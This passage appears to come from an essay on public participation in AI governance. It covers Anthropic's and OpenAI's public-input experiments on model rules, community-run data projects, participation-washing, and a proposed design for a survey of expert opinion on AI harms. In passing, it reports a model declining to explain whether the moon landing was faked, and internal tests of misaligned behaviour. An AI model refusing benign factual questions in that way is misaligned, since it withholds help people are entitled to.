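In Taiwan, legislation followed public deliberation. In March 2024, the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 people to reflect the population. They met online in small groups to discuss false and fraudulent content, including advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities. In July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who their advertisers are. The government already wanted to reduce fraud, so the law might have passed anyway, but the ministry could tell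 legislators that ordinary people had considered the arguments and wanted strict rules.

### A public vote on a chatbot's rules

AI companies have asked the public to help write the rules that shape their models. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and improve its own answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, tried replacing the company's list with one from the public.

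The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools did not let them match it by race. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because such people had given unusable answers in a pilot. The researchers thought this would not distort the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% had not, so the filter may have removed a large group whom AI would still affect.

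Participants voted on one another's proposed rules and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and proposed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the team removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and off-topic statements. The team counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as off-topic because changing a list of principles cannot give a model the means to report anyone.

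An algorithm then sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the team multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other:

group-aware consensus = (share of group A agreeing) × (share of group B agreeing)

If 95% of group A and 80% of group B agree with a statement, it scores 0.76. If all of group A but only 60% of group B agree, it scores 0.60. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at about 0.72, so the first statement would pass and the second would fail.

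*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly guards against this. The published groups had 708 and 386 members, so the second rule would have failed despite support from 86% of all voters. But the formula protects only groups that vote differently on many statements. Suppose group A included 50 blind people who all rejected a rule that everyone else in the group accepted. Group A's agreement would still be 93%, and the rule would pass if 90% of group B accepted it.

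About half of the ideas in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models performed almost equally on tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social characteristics tested, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, and the other declined to answer.

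This is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but weaker evidence that the public writes better rules than a company does, because the comparison involved only one constitution of each kind. More than half of the public's rules described what a model should do, while Anthropic's concentrated on what it should avoid. To test whether this difference explains the lower bias, researchers could rewrite Anthropic's rules to say what a model should do and train a third model on them.

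The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle about disability rights from this research. It has since replaced its list of principles with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The document lists several Claude models as authors and credits Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers, but its acknowledgements don't mention a public vote.

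Anthropic now also holds conversations with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes a session about how a mentor can help someone resist pressure to act against their values. The company then gave Claude a tool for reminding itself of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly in several internal tests. Using the tool also makes the model pause, so the pause may explain the improvement rather than the reminder. Testing a tool that returns an unrelated message would help separate the two effects. The case shows that people outside computing can suggest a useful technical experiment, though scholars and clergy, unlike data labellers, are used to being consulted.

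### A thousand people in 19 countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, Chile, India, Kenya and Japan. About a third lived in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language. Each person saw 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.

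The company then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The model's rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally.

According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people and postponed a decision on allowing erotica for adults, although participants supported both.

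OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not simply following the votes. Someone who ranks four answers to one request sees no harm in a persuasive letter to one voter, but the company has to consider what happens if someone requests a million of them. OpenAI could have put that argument to the participants and asked them again, but it never showed them the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether its interpretation matched what they wanted.

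OpenAI did publish participants' reasons. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 requests in *CoVal*. For each request, participants rated six ready-made criteria and could add their own, which no other participant saw or rated. The full version keeps contradictory criteria, while the condensed version keeps up to four compatible ones per request. The team warns that the condensed version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

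One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full set of criteria included explaining the Islamic context and leaving out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, but the condensed version includes neither. A developer who used only that version would not learn that people had disagreed about religion.

### Inquiries that the affected people run

The paid workers in the Data Workers' Inquiry describe harms in enough detail for a regulator or journalist to follow up, but the employers they criticise do not have to reply. A union with a collective agreement has more power to demand an answer, though on fewer subjects.

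A community can go further and build the technology itself. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, wanted software that could transcribe the Māori language, so in 2018 it ran a competition in which more than 2,500 people recorded about 310 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build a working speech-recognition system and kept control of the data, which it licenses for purposes that benefit Māori. The volunteers had a say in the project through an organisation they already knew. This approach suits a language tool better than a decision about whether an American company should release a dangerous model, which no community can make on its own.

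### When participation is only a token

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues distinguish three activities that people call participation. In the first, people do work that improves an AI system, such as labelling pictures, often for little or no pay. In the second, designers consult people briefly but keep the decision for themselves, which makes the participation token. In the third, designers share power with a community over a long period. Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the first or second to make a project look fair.

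Abeba Birhane and colleagues make a related argument in *Power to the People?* (2022), which discusses Te Hiku Media as a favourable example. They distinguish participation that only improves a system's performance from participation that lets people question its purpose. A company might, for example, pay speakers of a minority language to correct its transcripts, then sell the software to police who monitor them. The speakers would have taken part and made the software more accurate, but they would be worse off.

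Tahaei and colleagues cite a study by Groves and colleagues that found that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic often put business interests ahead of society's needs when they consult the public. Making Science Public (2025) notes that most community engagement still concerns how people apply AI and what the interface looks like, while technical staff keep control of the core design.

A reader can check for token participation with four questions:

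1. Who set the question? A panel that may discuss only how a chatbot should answer cannot say that a hospital should not buy one.
2. Who was paid? If the researchers earn a salary and the participants give up a day's wages, only people who can afford it will come.
3. Who had to respond? An organiser that promises a written reply to every recommendation can still refuse, but has to give a reason.
4. What changed? The answer should name a rule, a budget or a product, and compare it with the plan before the consultation.

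OpenAI's survey does fairly well on the last two questions, because the company reviewed the proposals, changed at least one rule and explained its main refusals. It does worse on the first, because OpenAI chose the requests and wrote the initial criteria. The Data Workers' Inquiry does well on the first two and poorly on the third.

An organiser may adopt only the suggestions it already liked, so a change made after a consultation does not prove that participants had influence. A change that hurt the organiser, for example by delaying a product or losing it a contract, would be better evidence. Even a token exercise can be useful, since a company that ignores its participants' wishes may still learn from them that its program fails for people with a stammer. That would make the company's judgement more accurate but do little for fairness.

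### A better study of expert opinion

No survey of AI risk seems to have combined the best parts of these methods. Suppose a research team wants to know which harms from AI deserve most attention over the next ten years. It could proceed like this:

1. Form a steering group with two members from each of five groups: AI researchers, critics of present harms, social scientists, policymakers and workers. It approves the questions and can add to them.
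2. Draw up a separate list of people for each group, from technical conferences, ethics and social science journals, government directories, and unions and employers' payrolls. Using several lists reduces coverage error, since someone missing from one may be on another.
3. Set a quota of 100 completed questionnaires per group and pay everyone the same hourly rate.
4. Ask people to describe their main worries in their own words before they see any list.
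5. Take the four harms that each group names most often and merge them into one list of up to 20, so that no group's worries disappear because another group is larger.
6. Ask everyone how serious each harm is, how likely it is and what they would do about it. Let them answer "don't know", and ask what each answer is based on.
7. Show everyone the reasons without saying which group they came from, and let people revise their answers, as in a Delphi study.
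8. Publish the results for each group separately, with the reasons and the answers from before and after the revision.

The quotas matter because small groups give unreliable figures. If a group were a random sample of 100 people, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 20 people, roughly the number of government employees in Pew's survey, the margin would be about 22 points. Tahaei and colleagues cite British health surveys in which one set of results put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another at 6%, while the majority group showed no such discrepancy.

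Hiding who gave each reason should help people judge it on its merits, but some reasons will reveal their source. For example, "our scanner stops counting when I help a colleague" plainly comes from a worker. The team would have to either edit out such details, which may be the most informative part, or let people guess who gave the reason.

The workers would also need some preparation, as the Manchester panel did. So would the AI researchers, since few of them know how a warehouse sets its targets. Whoever writes the briefing can influence the answers, so asking participants the open question before they read the briefing would at least record their initial views.

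### What it would cost

Paying each of the 500 participants $50 an hour for three hours would cost $75,000. Staff would also have to find the participants, translate the material and sort the written answers. The total would be far more than the cost of an emailed questionnaire, though not much for a government deciding how to regulate an industry.

Some quotas would be hard to fill however much a team spent. When researchers emailed 7,355 American state legislators, 129 offices replied. At that rate, a quota of 100 would need about 5,700 invitations, more than three-quarters of that list. If several teams did this every year, legislators would probably stop answering. A team might have to accept aides or retired officials, who are easier to reach but do not have to defend a vote.

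Workers may fear that an employer will recognise their answers, and officials may not be free to disagree with their minister. The more fully the team publishes participants' reasons, the easier the participants are to identify. The team could let them withhold particular answers from publication, but might then lose the most critical ones.

Many readers will still want a single number, and the team would have to decide whether to provide one. If 30% of the AI researchers and 80% of the workers wanted a legal limit on automated dismissal, weighting the two groups equally would give 55%. Weighting them by population would give almost exactly 80%, because workers far outnumber researchers. The team couldn't use a statistical rule to choose between these figures, because the choice depends on whether the reader wants to know what specialists think, what the public wants or what a negotiation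 between the groups might produce. The team could decline to publish an average, but journalists could easily calculate one, so it may be wiser to publish several and explain the assumptions behind each.

People can also belong to more than one group. A machine-learning researcher may be a leading critic of AI safety and a union member, and an economist may work for a ministry. The team could classify people by the list it found them on, which is easy to check, or let them classify themselves, which may describe them better. It should choose before seeing the answers, because moving a few people between groups of 100 could change a close result.

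The hardest choice is who picks the representatives. A union can nominate people who understand the subject and answer to its members, but it will tend to leave out non-members and may avoid anyone who disagrees with its policy. Drawing names from payrolls would reach non-members, but employers would have to supply the lists, and some of those chosen would have little to say about AI. Volunteers are keen and often well informed, but they may be more worried than everyone else, as the surveys of AI experts show. The team could fill half of the workers' places by nomination and half by lot, and publish the two groups' answers separately. Readers could then see how much the answers depended on how the workers were chosen.
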